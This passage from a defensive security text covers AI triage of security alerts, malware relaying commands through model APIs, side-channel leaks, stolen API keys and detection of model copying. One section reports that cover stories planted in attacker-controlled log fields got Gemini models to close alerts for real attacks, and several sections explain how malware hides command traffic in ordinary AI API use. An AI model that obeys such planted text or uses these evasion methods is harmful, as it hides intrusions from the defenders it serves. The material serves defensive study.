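The experiment therefore gives little support to Axelsson's fear that people start to ignore alarms when half or more are false. But it took less than an hour and the participants knew they were being studied, so it can't show what happens to an analyst after a year of alerts that are 99% false.

Professional analysts make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a working centre to judge real alarms from their own network and explain each decision. 83% of the decisions were correct, but correct explanations were rare. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to train an AI system on analysts' past decisions as if they were always right.

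### Language models that triage alerts

A language model can check an alert in seconds, so it could in principle work through all 10,099. The danger is that nobody may look again at an alert the model closes.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 225 of them related to attacks. The model could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to close or escalate each alert. It wrongly dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts under the best of five common ways of organising its work, and 70.2% under the worst.

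The model often dismissed attack alerts because its searches found nothing. Using a method in which each result guides the next search, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One kind of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

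The researchers then designed AIDA, a system in which one agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without access to the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, it missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods, almost entirely because it passed on more real attacks. About 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms.

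The debate between agents probably contributed less than the better search. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same as the full system. The other two agents mainly reduced false alarms.

If AIDA's error rates held for the day's 10,099 alerts, about 96 correct alerts and 117 false ones would remain, and the model fees would be about $1,100. That would be very good value, but the benchmark's benign alerts may be unusually easy to recognise. More than 40% of them were ordinary successful logins to a mail server. Also, nearly all of the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning that each trigger many alerts, so a model can dismiss some of those alerts and still detect the attack.

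Canale counted whole attacks instead of alerts. In his simulation, two of Google's models, Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, each cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around 3. But of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 and flash-lite for 17, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue.

Attackers can also influence the model through text they control, such as the name of a program or the reason given for a login. Direct commands to ignore the alert rarely worked. Plausible cover stories worked more often, such as a command line suggesting that the operations team had approved an urgent repair. An attacker allowed eight attempts got flash-lite to close 56% of the attacks it had previously escalated. For Gemini 4 the figure was 17%, and all of those successes came on the first attempt.

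Results look better when the model doesn't have to find the evidence itself. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 alerts, half of them true, and supplied the recorded traffic for each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 true alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones, so it wrongly kept 8% of the false alerts. At that rate, a queue with 10,000 false alerts would still contain 800 of them beside the 99 correct alerts.

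Canale found that it is safer to limit in advance which alerts the model can close. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model can close other alerts only if it reports high confidence. Over three simulated periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The limits reduce the risk of dismissing real attacks but don't remove it, since Gemini 4 dismissed four in three new periods.

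### Why automatic blocking needs a stricter threshold

A false block usually does far more harm than a false alert. If the detector in the worked example blocked every flow it flagged, and its errors were random, about 86% of the company's 5,000 machines would lose at least one legitimate connection each day.

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose it costs $10 to check an alert, and catching an attack saves $50,000. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.02%. Suppose also that blocking a machine immediately, instead of waiting for an analyst, saves $20,000 if the attack is real. If wrongly cutting off a laptop costs $2,000, blocking it is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack exceeds 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. For a payment server that costs $100,000 to interrupt, the threshold is about 83%. The same alert can therefore justify an investigation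 but not a block. AI companies face a similar choice when a classifier can block paying customers by mistake.

Security products can limit automatic blocking through their settings. Vectra AI's *Traffic Lockdown* describes automatic blocking as optional. A machine must reach the customer's thresholds for both urgency and importance, and the block ends after 1 to 24 hours. *Host Lockdown (EDR)*, also from Vectra AI, describes another form of blocking, which requires a machine to pass thresholds for privilege, threat and certainty. A high importance threshold limits automatic blocking to the machines where an attack would do most harm, but a mistaken block may also be most disruptive there.

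Freezing an account because of a false alarm disrupts service for a legitimate user. In a press release, *Vectra expands intelligent cyberattack detection and response capabilities with CrowdStrike*, Vectra AI promised that its lockdown feature could "surgically freeze account access and avoid service disruption", but that holds only when the account really is compromised.

Waiting for a person to act can also do harm. In *To Be XOR Not to Be*, the security company Darktrace describes a customer whose infected device made hundreds of thousands of connections to its attackers before staff removed it from the network. Darktrace's product had been set to ask for human confirmation before blocking. The company claims that automatic blocking would have prevented the attack entirely. That claim is hard to verify, and Darktrace has an interest in making it, but a quick block would probably have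 helped. In 2013, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, the retailer Target's new $1.6 million detection system flagged the malware that was stealing customers' card data, but its security staff had turned off automatic deletion and then took no action on the alarm.

Companies can start by requiring human confirmation for each action. Darktrace's *Autonomous Response* states that many customers begin this way and switch to full automation within weeks. Companies can also restrict automatic action to certain devices or times of day. A smaller action does less harm when it is mistaken, so the threshold for taking it can be lower. On the infected device, Darktrace's product would have blocked outgoing connections for one hour. On the login server, blocking only the unfamiliar address would interrupt the theft while still letting staff log in. If the transfer turned out to be the new backup,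 the IT department could run it again the next night.

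## SesameOp: malicious traffic sent to a legitimate model API

SesameOp is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep control of an infected machine. It received its commands through OpenAI's API rather than from a server the attackers ran. Microsoft (2025) described it in November 2025. To a network sensor, its traffic was an encrypted connection to the same address that OpenAI's ordinary customers use.

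Microsoft's incident response team discovered the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while investigating an intrusion that had already lasted several months. The team concluded that the intruders wanted long-term access for espionage. It found the backdoor by searching the infected machines, not by following up a network alert. The intruders had hidden malicious code libraries in utilities for Visual Studio, Microsoft's software for programmers. The team searched for other utilities that loaded unusual libraries and found SesameOp among the files this turned up.

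The backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build custom assistants and store messages for them. It exchanged messages with the attackers through this API and never requested any output from a model. The attackers left an encrypted command as a stored message. SesameOp fetched the message, ran the command and posted the encrypted result as a new message. If there was no command, it read a waiting time set by the attackers and paused for that long.

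Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and an account that the attackers had probably used. OpenAI already planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but other services that store text for their customers could serve the same purpose.

### What encryption leaves visible

Many companies block connections to a list of known bad addresses. This works against a server that attackers have rented, but SesameOp connected to api.openai.com. Blocking that address would also cut off every employee and program that uses it legitimately. In 2025 the security company Netskope found that 66% of organisations had users making API calls to api.openai.com. A company can still block the address for machines that have no reason to contact a model, if it knows which machines those are.

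Encryption hides the requests and replies, but defenders can still use several facts about each connection:

- **The machine, timing and volume.** Flow records contain all three.
- **The program.** A network sensor can't identify it, but security software on the machine can.
- **The handshake fingerprint.** The protocol versions and encryption methods that a program offers when it opens the connection give a rough clue to which program it is.

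Microsoft published a search that its customers can run on their own records. For each program, it counts the connections to api.openai.com, the devices that made them and the days when they occurred. In most companies, browsers and coding tools would make many connections from many devices, so a program that connects every day from only one device would stand out.

Neither the program's name nor the fingerprint is conclusive. SesameOp ran inside a legitimate program, so the records may contain only that program's name. The fingerprint depends mostly on the program's networking library. SesameOp was written for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, so its fingerprint may well have matched those of many harmless .NET programs.

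### A developer's workstation and a database server

Suppose two machines in a company connect to the same model endpoint. One is a developer's workstation running a coding assistant. The other is a database server infected with a backdoor that checks for commands every, say, five minutes.

| | Developer's workstation | Database server |
|---|---|---|
| Connections per day | 600 | 288 |
| Hours | 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. | Day and night |
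| Average gap between connections | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Standard deviation of the gaps | 240 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Data sent per day | 60 MB | 0.4 MB |
| Days with a connection in the previous month | 21 | 0 |

A detector with one baseline for the whole company would rank the developer's workstation as more suspicious than the server, because the workstation makes twice as many connections and sends about 150 times as much data. A detector for large uploads would also miss the server, because if its baseline were like the login server's, another 0.4 megabytes would be less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

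Comparing each machine with its own past and with similar machines works better. The workstation has contacted the endpoint every working day for a month, while the server never has, and probably no other database server has either.

The gaps between connections are a second clue. Their standard deviation divided by their average is 4 for the workstation, because a developer sends requests in bursts with long breaks between them. For the server the ratio is 0.01, which suggests a timer. Attackers can disguise the timer by varying the wait. If the backdoor waits a random time between one and nine minutes, the ratio rises to about 0.46. Attackers can also make it wait a whole day between connections, which leaves too few to reveal a pattern quickly.

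A detector can still flag that a server has started contacting a model endpoint, even if the malware varies the wait between requests. But it needs a baseline from before the infection, and the intruders in the SesameOp case had been present for months.

An alert for any server that contacts a model endpoint for the first time also takes little work to run. Suppose the company has 500 servers, and five of them start using a model for a legitimate reason each month. That makes 60 false alarms a year, or ten hours of work at ten minutes each. If there is one real case every two years, precision is below 1%, but the company can easily check every alert.

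Somebody has to check, because a harmless program can produce the same figures. For example, the IT department might install a tool that sends the database's error log to a model every five minutes for a summary.

The backdoor would be much harder to find on the developer's workstation, where the endpoint is familiar and the 288 regular connections mix with 600 irregular ones. Counting each program's connections separately would help, as would checking the traffic from hours when nobody is using the workstation.

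### Whisper Leak: how much sizes and timing reveal

Packet sizes and timing can reveal the topic of a conversation with a model. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, studied this in *Whisper Leak* from the point of view of an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many providers send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user doesn't have to wait for the whole reply. The usual encryption hides the text but not its length, because the encrypted version is longer only by a fixed amount. An eavesdropper can therefore record the sizes of the messages that make up each reply and the time between them.

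The researchers tested 28 models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained supervised classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic, and kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

For 12 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure closely related to average precision, where random guessing would score about 50%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. The score for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was 83.5%, perhaps partly because it sent tokens in larger batches of about 55. The classifiers usually needed only packet sizes.

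Half of the traffic in such a test is about the target topic, but the share would be far smaller in the traffic a real eavesdropper sees. The researchers therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at a true-positive rate of 20%.

The data don't really support a precision of 100%. With at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model, a test with no false alarms can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.01%. At that rate, the eavesdropper would get five false alarms for every correct alert, a precision of about 17%. The projections are also very unstable. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the true-positive rate rose from 20% to 50%. Microsoft (2025) also warns that the amount and variety of the test data limit these estimates. The study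 is still strong evidence that encrypted traffic reveals something about a conversation's topic.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced countermeasures by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, and Mistral does something similar. The researchers also tested sending tokens in groups and adding fake packets as defences.

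| Defence | Model tested | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions matter a great deal when the topic is rare, even though they look small. In the main test, GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service scored 93.4%, and its projected precision was 2.3% at a true-positive rate of 10%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own service too low for a practical attack. A drawback of fake packets is that they typically double or triple the traffic.

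Padding protects users but also removes information that a company's defenders could use. A streamed reply from a model normally arrives in many small pieces over several seconds. SesameOp only fetched stored messages, so its replies probably arrived all at once. A classifier might learn to tell the two apart, but random padding makes the sizes less useful for this. Padding doesn't hide the destination, the time or the approximate volume, which are enough to find the database server in the example.

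Whisper Leak also does not show that defenders could recognise malware this way. Its classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled examples of one topic, but few defenders have any recorded traffic from a backdoor like SesameOp.

### What the provider and the victim can each observe

Unlike the victim's security team, OpenAI could see which account and key each request used and which API functions it called. An account that keeps creating assistants and messages but never runs a model is unusual, and SesameOp also labelled its storage with the names of infected machines. The provider can compare an account with those of all its other customers, and one account may link several victims. But OpenAI could not have read the commands, because the attackers had encrypted them separately.

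The victim's team knew which machine made the connection and what that machine was for. OpenAI would have had only a source address, often one that a whole office shares, and couldn't have known that the requests came from a server with no reason to use a model. The team could also examine the malware, which contained the API key. The investigation began on the victim's side, and OpenAI could then find and close the account.

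Malware can also relay commands through an AI assistant without an API key or account, so the provider has neither to disable. *AI Assistants Used as Covert Command-and-Control Relays*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that researchers at the security company Check Point demonstrated this with the public web pages of Microsoft Copilot and Grok, xAI's chatbot. The malware asks the assistant to summarise a web page that the attackers control, and the summary contains the next command. The researchers did not attack a real victim.

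### Malware that calls models in 2026

In October 2026, *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) described a remote-control tool for Windows that Cisco Talos had found in use. Its operators send commands from their own server, but they can also have the infected machine send stolen data to an OpenAI model for analysis, so the request comes from the victim's address. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that if the operators supply no key, the malware looks for an OpenAI key stored on the machine. If it finds and uses one, OpenAI's records show a real customer using its own key from its usual address.

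NIK C2 is easier to detect in another respect because, as a fallback, it contacts the attackers' server every 250 milliseconds, or about 346,000 times a day. Once defenders know about that server, they can block it with a list of bad addresses.

A month earlier, *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) had described CLOSEDQUORUM, malware designed to have up to four commercial AI models vote on its next action, such as stealing passwords. Talos could not confirm that anyone had used it, and the version it analysed had only placeholder keys. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models*, the researchers recommended looking for unfamiliar programs that contact AI providers and for similar requests to several models within a short time. The second pattern seems fairly distinctive, although software that compares models or switches between providers would also match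 it.

Other malware only imitates model traffic. Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* (November 2025) describes a program that contacted a server unconnected with OpenAI but used the same path as OpenAI's API, /v1/chat/completions. Its requests lacked the fields that name a model and contain the conversation, so a company that decrypts its traffic could detect them with a rule. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a criminal controlled eight computers at a dental clinic through a server with similar paths. The computers contacted it every five seconds. In both cases the destination itself was suspicious, unlike SesameOp's.

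Known cases of malware with built-in AI are still rare. Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented families but found nine, some of them only researchers' demonstrations, according to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026). Months of further searching produced 20 more samples. There may be many others, since this kind of malware is designed to blend in.

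### AI agents make the traffic ordinary

Legitimate programs increasingly behave like the database server in the example. Netskope (2026) found that 75% of organisations used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and 58% used OpenAI's Codex, compared with less than 1% for each a year earlier. The share using platforms for building AI software rose from 51% to 92%, and a typical organisation's weekly prompts rose from 1,498 to 4,731. The data run from June 2025 to July 2026 (Canzanese, 2026, *Beyond Shadow AI*). Netskope sells security products for AI, and its customers may not be typical, but the increase is too large to doubt.

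An agent can work through the night, run on a server and check for new tasks at fixed intervals. This drift is particularly awkward because normal traffic is becoming more like the attack. If 40 of the company's 500 servers started using a model each month instead of five, reviewing the first-contact alerts would take about 80 hours a year instead of ten.

A company can make malicious traffic easier to detect by keeping a list of the machines and programs allowed to use a model. It can also send all model API traffic through a gateway that decrypts requests and accepts only the company's own API keys. The gateway would have stopped SesameOp, which used the attackers' key, without needing a baseline. It would not stop NIK C2 when the malware uses a key found on the victim's machine.

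## Stolen keys and resold access: detecting a change in how an account is used

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to show which account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money, much as with a credit card number. A website can ask a person for a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone, but a program running unattended has nobody to enter the code, so the key is often the only proof.

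A key to one of the strongest AI models is worth stealing because the model is expensive to use. A thief can use the model for free, sell access to other people, or commit crimes that the AI company will trace to the key's owner. Malware such as NIK C2 searches infected machines for keys, but many thieves don't need malware because developers accidentally publish keys in their code.

### From LLMjacking to a resale market

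The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for gaining illegal access to a large language model, usually with stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a system running vulnerable software, took its cloud credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosted models. They probably planned to sell access, since their requests came from software that lets many users share a pool of keys.

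Brucato estimated that such a theft could cost the victim $46,080 a day. The estimate assumes that the thief processes 500,000 tokens a minute, the initial limit for Claude 2, in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

This is a worst-case estimate rather than an actual bill. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in model requests during July 2024. According to CyberInsider, most of the prompts were for role-playing conversations.

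The same month, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, as ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group responsible, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Some members built tools to bypass AI services' safeguards, others supplied these tools and resold access, and their buyers made sexual images of celebrities and other banned content. The keys came from public sources, where their owners had left them exposed.

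Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and got court permission to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By then some members had begun to blame each other, which Microsoft considers a sign of deterrence. The lawsuit disrupted this group, but the wider trade kept growing. Google's researchers saw more buyers and sellers of AI accounts in 2026, and the average advertised price per account more than doubled during the year, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

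Okta, which sells login systems, found resellers offering access at 70% to 90% below subscription prices. Some buyers want to save money, while others want to hide who they are or live in countries where the AI company doesn't offer its models. The campaigns to copy models relied on similar proxy networks. Buyers take risks, because a reseller can read their prompts and may secretly supply a cheaper model.

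Resold access doesn't always come from stolen keys. One service with 872 active users openly explained that it collected accounts with free introductory credit and spread its customers' requests across them. An account that a reseller opened has carried the reseller's traffic from the first day, so it has no earlier legitimate use to compare with, as a stolen key does. The AI company has to find such accounts by other means, such as comparing them with other customers or checking identities when people sign up.

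### How quickly thieves find a key

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new keys, passwords and similar secrets in public code there in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). Deleting a key from the code doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps old versions and the key works until someone revokes it. More than 64% of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

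AI agents have made the search faster. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) described attackers whose agents searched GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in to a company's systems. In one case, an agent found such a secret, logged in, and began taking data from the company's store of passwords and keys five minutes after starting its search. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service, but it corrected them about 28 seconds later. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time from this one case, not an average. The secret was not a key to an AI model, but an agent can search for AI model keys in the same way.

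Amazon described a campaign in which agents took model keys from poorly protected AI applications for about a month from October 3, 2026, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The agents tested the keys, added the working ones to a shared pool and used the pool to pay for their own model use while they looked for more keys.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, measured the time from theft to first use with decoys. The author, a security researcher, placed fake Amazon credentials on servers set up to attract attackers. One attacker took 53 of them in six days and tried them on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds of each theft. This leaves an owner almost no time to revoke an exposed key before its first use, but a detector can still limit how long the misuse lasts.

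### Comparing a key with its own history

Requests made with a stolen but valid key are themselves valid, so a system that looks for failed logins won't detect them. A signature can sometimes catch the moment when a thief tests a key. The attackers in Brucato's case asked Claude for a reply of −1 tokens. The request failed at no cost, but the error message confirmed that the credentials had access to the model. Sysdig published a rule that flags this type of error, but it would also match an honest programmer's mistake and would miss a thief who tested the key with an ordinary short question.

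The other option is to give each key its own baseline. Suppose an online shop has a key for its customer-service chatbot, which sent these numbers of requests last week:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 1,150 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 950 | 850 | 900 |

The mean is 1,000. To get the standard deviation, take each day's difference from the mean, square it, average the seven squares and take the square root. The squares add up to 70,000, so their average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 100. The deviation score of a new day is then:

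Score = (requests that day − 1,000) / 100

With a threshold of 4, the detector raises an alert above 1,400 requests. The following Monday, a thief sends 3,000 requests on top of the chatbot's usual 1,000. The score is (4,000 − 1,000) / 100 = 30, far above the threshold.

Now suppose nobody has stolen the key, but the shop launches a popular new product that Monday and customers ask the chatbot 3,000 extra questions. The total is again 4,000 and the score is still 30. As with the login server's backup, the score can't show whether the owner approved the change.

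Other measurements may separate the two cases. For each request, Amazon's logs, for example, record the time, region, source address, model and client software (the program that sends the request). In this invented example, a chatbot request costs 1 cent, while the thief uses a stronger model around the clock at 30 cents a request.

| | Normal day | Stolen key | Product launch |
|---|---|---|---|
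| Requests | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Spend | $10 | $910 | $40 |
| Models called | One small model | The small model and an expensive one | One small model |
| Source addresses | Germany | Germany and three other countries | Germany |
| Client software | The shop's chatbot | The chatbot and an unfamiliar program | The shop's chatbot |
| Requests from midnight to 6 a.m. | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Spend can reveal a theft that the request count misses. If the thief sends only 200 requests a day, the total is 1,200 and the score is 2, well below the threshold. But those 200 requests cost $60. Normal daily spend has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $1, so the extra $60 gives a spend score of 60.

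None of these signs is conclusive. The shop might launch its product in Japan with a new chatbot that uses a stronger model, which would change every row of the table. Hour of day is a particularly weak sign, because many honest customers run programs overnight or have staff abroad. Okta reports that Anthropic built a system to find resellers partly by signs of Asian time zones, but later said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods.

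For an AI company with many customers, launches can easily outnumber thefts. Suppose it has a million keys, and each month 10,000 of them exceed the threshold for legitimate reasons and 100 because of theft. Precision is 100/10,100, or about 1%. If an alert also requires that an unfamiliar program is using the key, 500 legitimate surges and 90 thefts might remain, which raises precision to about 15% but misses ten thefts.

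Theft is harder to detect when a key's normal use is heavy and irregular. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 of credit over three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. METR's staff were used to large experiments and to strange error messages, many of them unrelated to high usage. If a laboratory normally spends $50,000 a day with a standard deviation of $40,000, an extra $29,000 raises the score by only 0.7. Giving each project its own key would make each key's baseline steadier, so a theft would stand out more.

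The length of the counting period also affects detection speed and false alarms. A detector that checks daily totals may not raise an alert until the thief has had the key for most of a day. Checking hourly totals is faster, but they vary more and create 24 times as many chances for a false alarm.

Decoy keys avoid most of these problems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so almost every alert is correct, and the owner needs no baseline or threshold. But a decoy won't detect someone who steals only the real key.

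### Apigee's written rules and learned models

Many companies already use general API-security tools. Apigee, Google's API management product, processes the requests that other programs send to a company's services. Google Cloud's documentation for Apigee's security add-on lists six written rules and two learned models. The table leaves out the rule about unusually large replies.

| Name | Kind | What it detects |
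|---|---|---|
| Flooder | Written rule | One address sends a high share of the traffic in five minutes |
| Brute Guessor | Written rule | A high share of responses in 24 hours are errors |
| Robot Abuser | Written rule | Many requests in 24 hours end in a refusal |
| OAuth Abuser | Written rule | Many login sessions in 24 hours come from few kinds of client software |
| TorListRule | Written rule | Requests arrive through Tor, a network that hides their origin |
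| Advanced API Scraper | Learned model | Someone is extracting information from the API in bulk |
| Advanced Anomaly Detection | Learned model | Traffic shifts significantly from its usual pattern |

The written rules would catch a careless thief, such as one who tries thousands of invalid keys and gets an error each time. They would probably miss a thief who has one working key and sends a moderate number of requests from several ordinary addresses.

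Advanced Anomaly Detection might do better because it learns from the customer's own traffic, including volume, errors, request size, delays and location. It resembles an anomaly detector but may not learn from normal traffic alone, because Google writes that it also trains its models on traffic with known threats. Google withholds the details to make the model harder to evade.

The model looks for shifts across a whole environment, a group of APIs that a company runs together, rather than in the use of a single key. If an environment averages a million requests a day with a standard deviation of 50,000, the thief's 3,000 extra requests would raise the total by only 0.06 standard deviations. The company would still need a baseline for each key to notice a change that small.

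Google recommends giving Apigee's model at least two weeks of past traffic, and preferably 12. It advises new customers to be careful about acting on alerts until they have 12 weeks of data. The model can allow for a busy holiday if its data includes the same holiday in an earlier year. A first product launch has no precedent in the data, so it may well trigger an alert. Customers can set Apigee to block flagged traffic automatically, which could stop the shop's chatbot from working on its busiest day.

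### Choosing a response

A company that suspects theft can respond in several ways, with different costs if it is wrong.

| Response | If the key is stolen | If the use is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the owner | The thief continues until the owner acts | The owner reads an unnecessary message |
| Cap spending | Losses stop at the cap | The service stops if demand exceeds the cap |
| Require verification | The thief is locked out unless they can pass the check | The service may pause until someone responds |
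| Revoke the key | The thief loses access through that key at once | Every program that uses the key fails until someone replaces it |

A mistaken notification does little harm, so the AI company can notify owners even when precision is 1%, but notification can be too slow. In the chatbot example, the thief spends about $38 an hour, so waiting 12 hours for the owner to wake up costs about $450. At the rate in Brucato's worst case, the same wait would cost $23,040. The company can reasonably respond more strongly when the thief is spending quickly.

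A spending cap also limits losses without a detector. With a cap of $100 a day, the product launch would cost $40 and go ahead normally, while the theft would stop at $100 instead of $910. But the chatbot would stop too, because it shares the key. A patient thief could stay just below the cap and still take about $90 a day, or $2,700 a month, so the owner also needs a baseline. METR couldn't set a limit on its stolen key, and has since added spending alerts where possible.

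Verification suits doubtful cases, such as a sudden surge of requests from a new country. The AI company can ask the account's owner to log in and confirm the change, and meanwhile let the chatbot continue at its normal rate. This is a smaller step than checking the identity of every new customer.

Revoking a key is the right response when it has appeared in public code, since its owner can no longer control who has a copy. Help Net Security advises companies to find out which programs depend on a key before they replace it, so that the change doesn't cause an outage. Companies also need to look for anything the thief left behind. METR's attacker had installed a second way into the machine, and revoking the API key would not have removed it.

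Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire after a short time. Okta sells a system for this, but the advice is sound, because a reseller can't do much with a credential that stops working within the hour. Short-lived tokens won't help if the thief also has the secret that the program uses to request new ones.

### Who pays when detection is late

The account's owner usually gets the bill. A small development company in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026, someone used its key to run up charges of $82,314 in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company asked Google for relief but had received none by early March. The charges for those two days were more than 450 times the usual monthly bill, so even a crude baseline would have caught the change.

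The AI company bears the cost when a thief uses free credit. The $600,000 stolen from METR was credit a model developer had given it, and resellers who collect introductory offers also use computing time nobody has paid for. An AI company therefore has a stronger financial reason to detect fraudulent accounts than stolen keys whose owners will pay the bill, although a customer billed $82,000 may well leave.

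## From PRADA to distribution tests: finding model copying in streams of queries

A company that wants to copy a model can open and pay for its own accounts and ask reasonable questions. For example, to build a cheap medical chatbot, it might ask a strong model "Which painkillers are safe to take with warfarin?", store the answer, and do the same with 50,000 other questions. It then trains its own model on the questions and answers. A pharmacist might ask any one of these questions, but few pharmacists would ask about every area of medicine.

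Researchers call this kind of copying "model extraction." Many of their detectors examine a large number of queries together and test whether the distribution of those queries over possible topics and wordings differs from that of ordinary traffic.

### PRADA: distances between one client's queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into the first general test. Earlier monitors measured how much of the input range a client had explored, but they worked only for simple models such as decision trees.

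PRADA protects image classifiers, such as a model that reads handwritten digits. The copying methods of the time were designed for a copier who had few real images and made the rest by altering them. One method changes each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A digit image has 784 pixels, so an altered image lies about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8 from its original. Thousands of such queries produce a spike of distances near 2.8, while the distances between an ordinary client's images are closer to a bell curve.

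PRADA looks for such spikes in four steps:

1. For each new image, it finds the most similar earlier image from the same client that the model put in the same class, and records the distance.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, W, which is close to 1 when the values follow a bell curve and lower when they don't.
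4. It raises an alert if W is below a threshold.

The defender chooses the threshold from benign queries alone, so PRADA is an anomaly detector.

On the digit model, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 caught all three copying methods tested and gave no false positives. Two of them began sending altered images after 100 queries, and PRADA raised an alert by query 130. The third sent 5,000 random images first, and PRADA caught it after 5,560 queries.

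A model that recognises road signs was harder to protect. A threshold of 0.87 gave no false positives but missed one of four copying methods. Raising it to 0.94 caught all four, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% for most kinds of client. But it also raised many false alarms on a simulated car that sent several pictures of each sign as it approached. Those pictures are nearly identical and very different from pictures of the next sign, so the distances between them don't follow a bell curve either.

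PRADA also judges only one client at a time, so a copier with enough accounts can avoid it, as Juuti and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated that a copier with a single account could hide by sending 3 to 10 useless queries for every useful one. *D-ADD* (2025) shows that PRADA struggles with copiers who send natural images from another collection instead of altered ones. This weakness is serious for language models because anyone can find millions of natural questions and sentences to send.

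### From single queries to traffic windows

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) adapted the idea to text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Their detector makes a single decision about each traffic window, which is a batch of requests from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It doesn't identify which queries in the window are suspicious.

The detector first uses a small language model to convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Queries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so "Which painkillers are safe with warfarin?" lies close to "Can I take ibuprofen with blood thinners?" and far from "Write a poem about my cat". A window of 1,500 queries becomes a cloud of 1,500 points. The detector then checks whether this cloud has the same shape and position as a cloud of benign queries.

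### Maximum mean discrepancy

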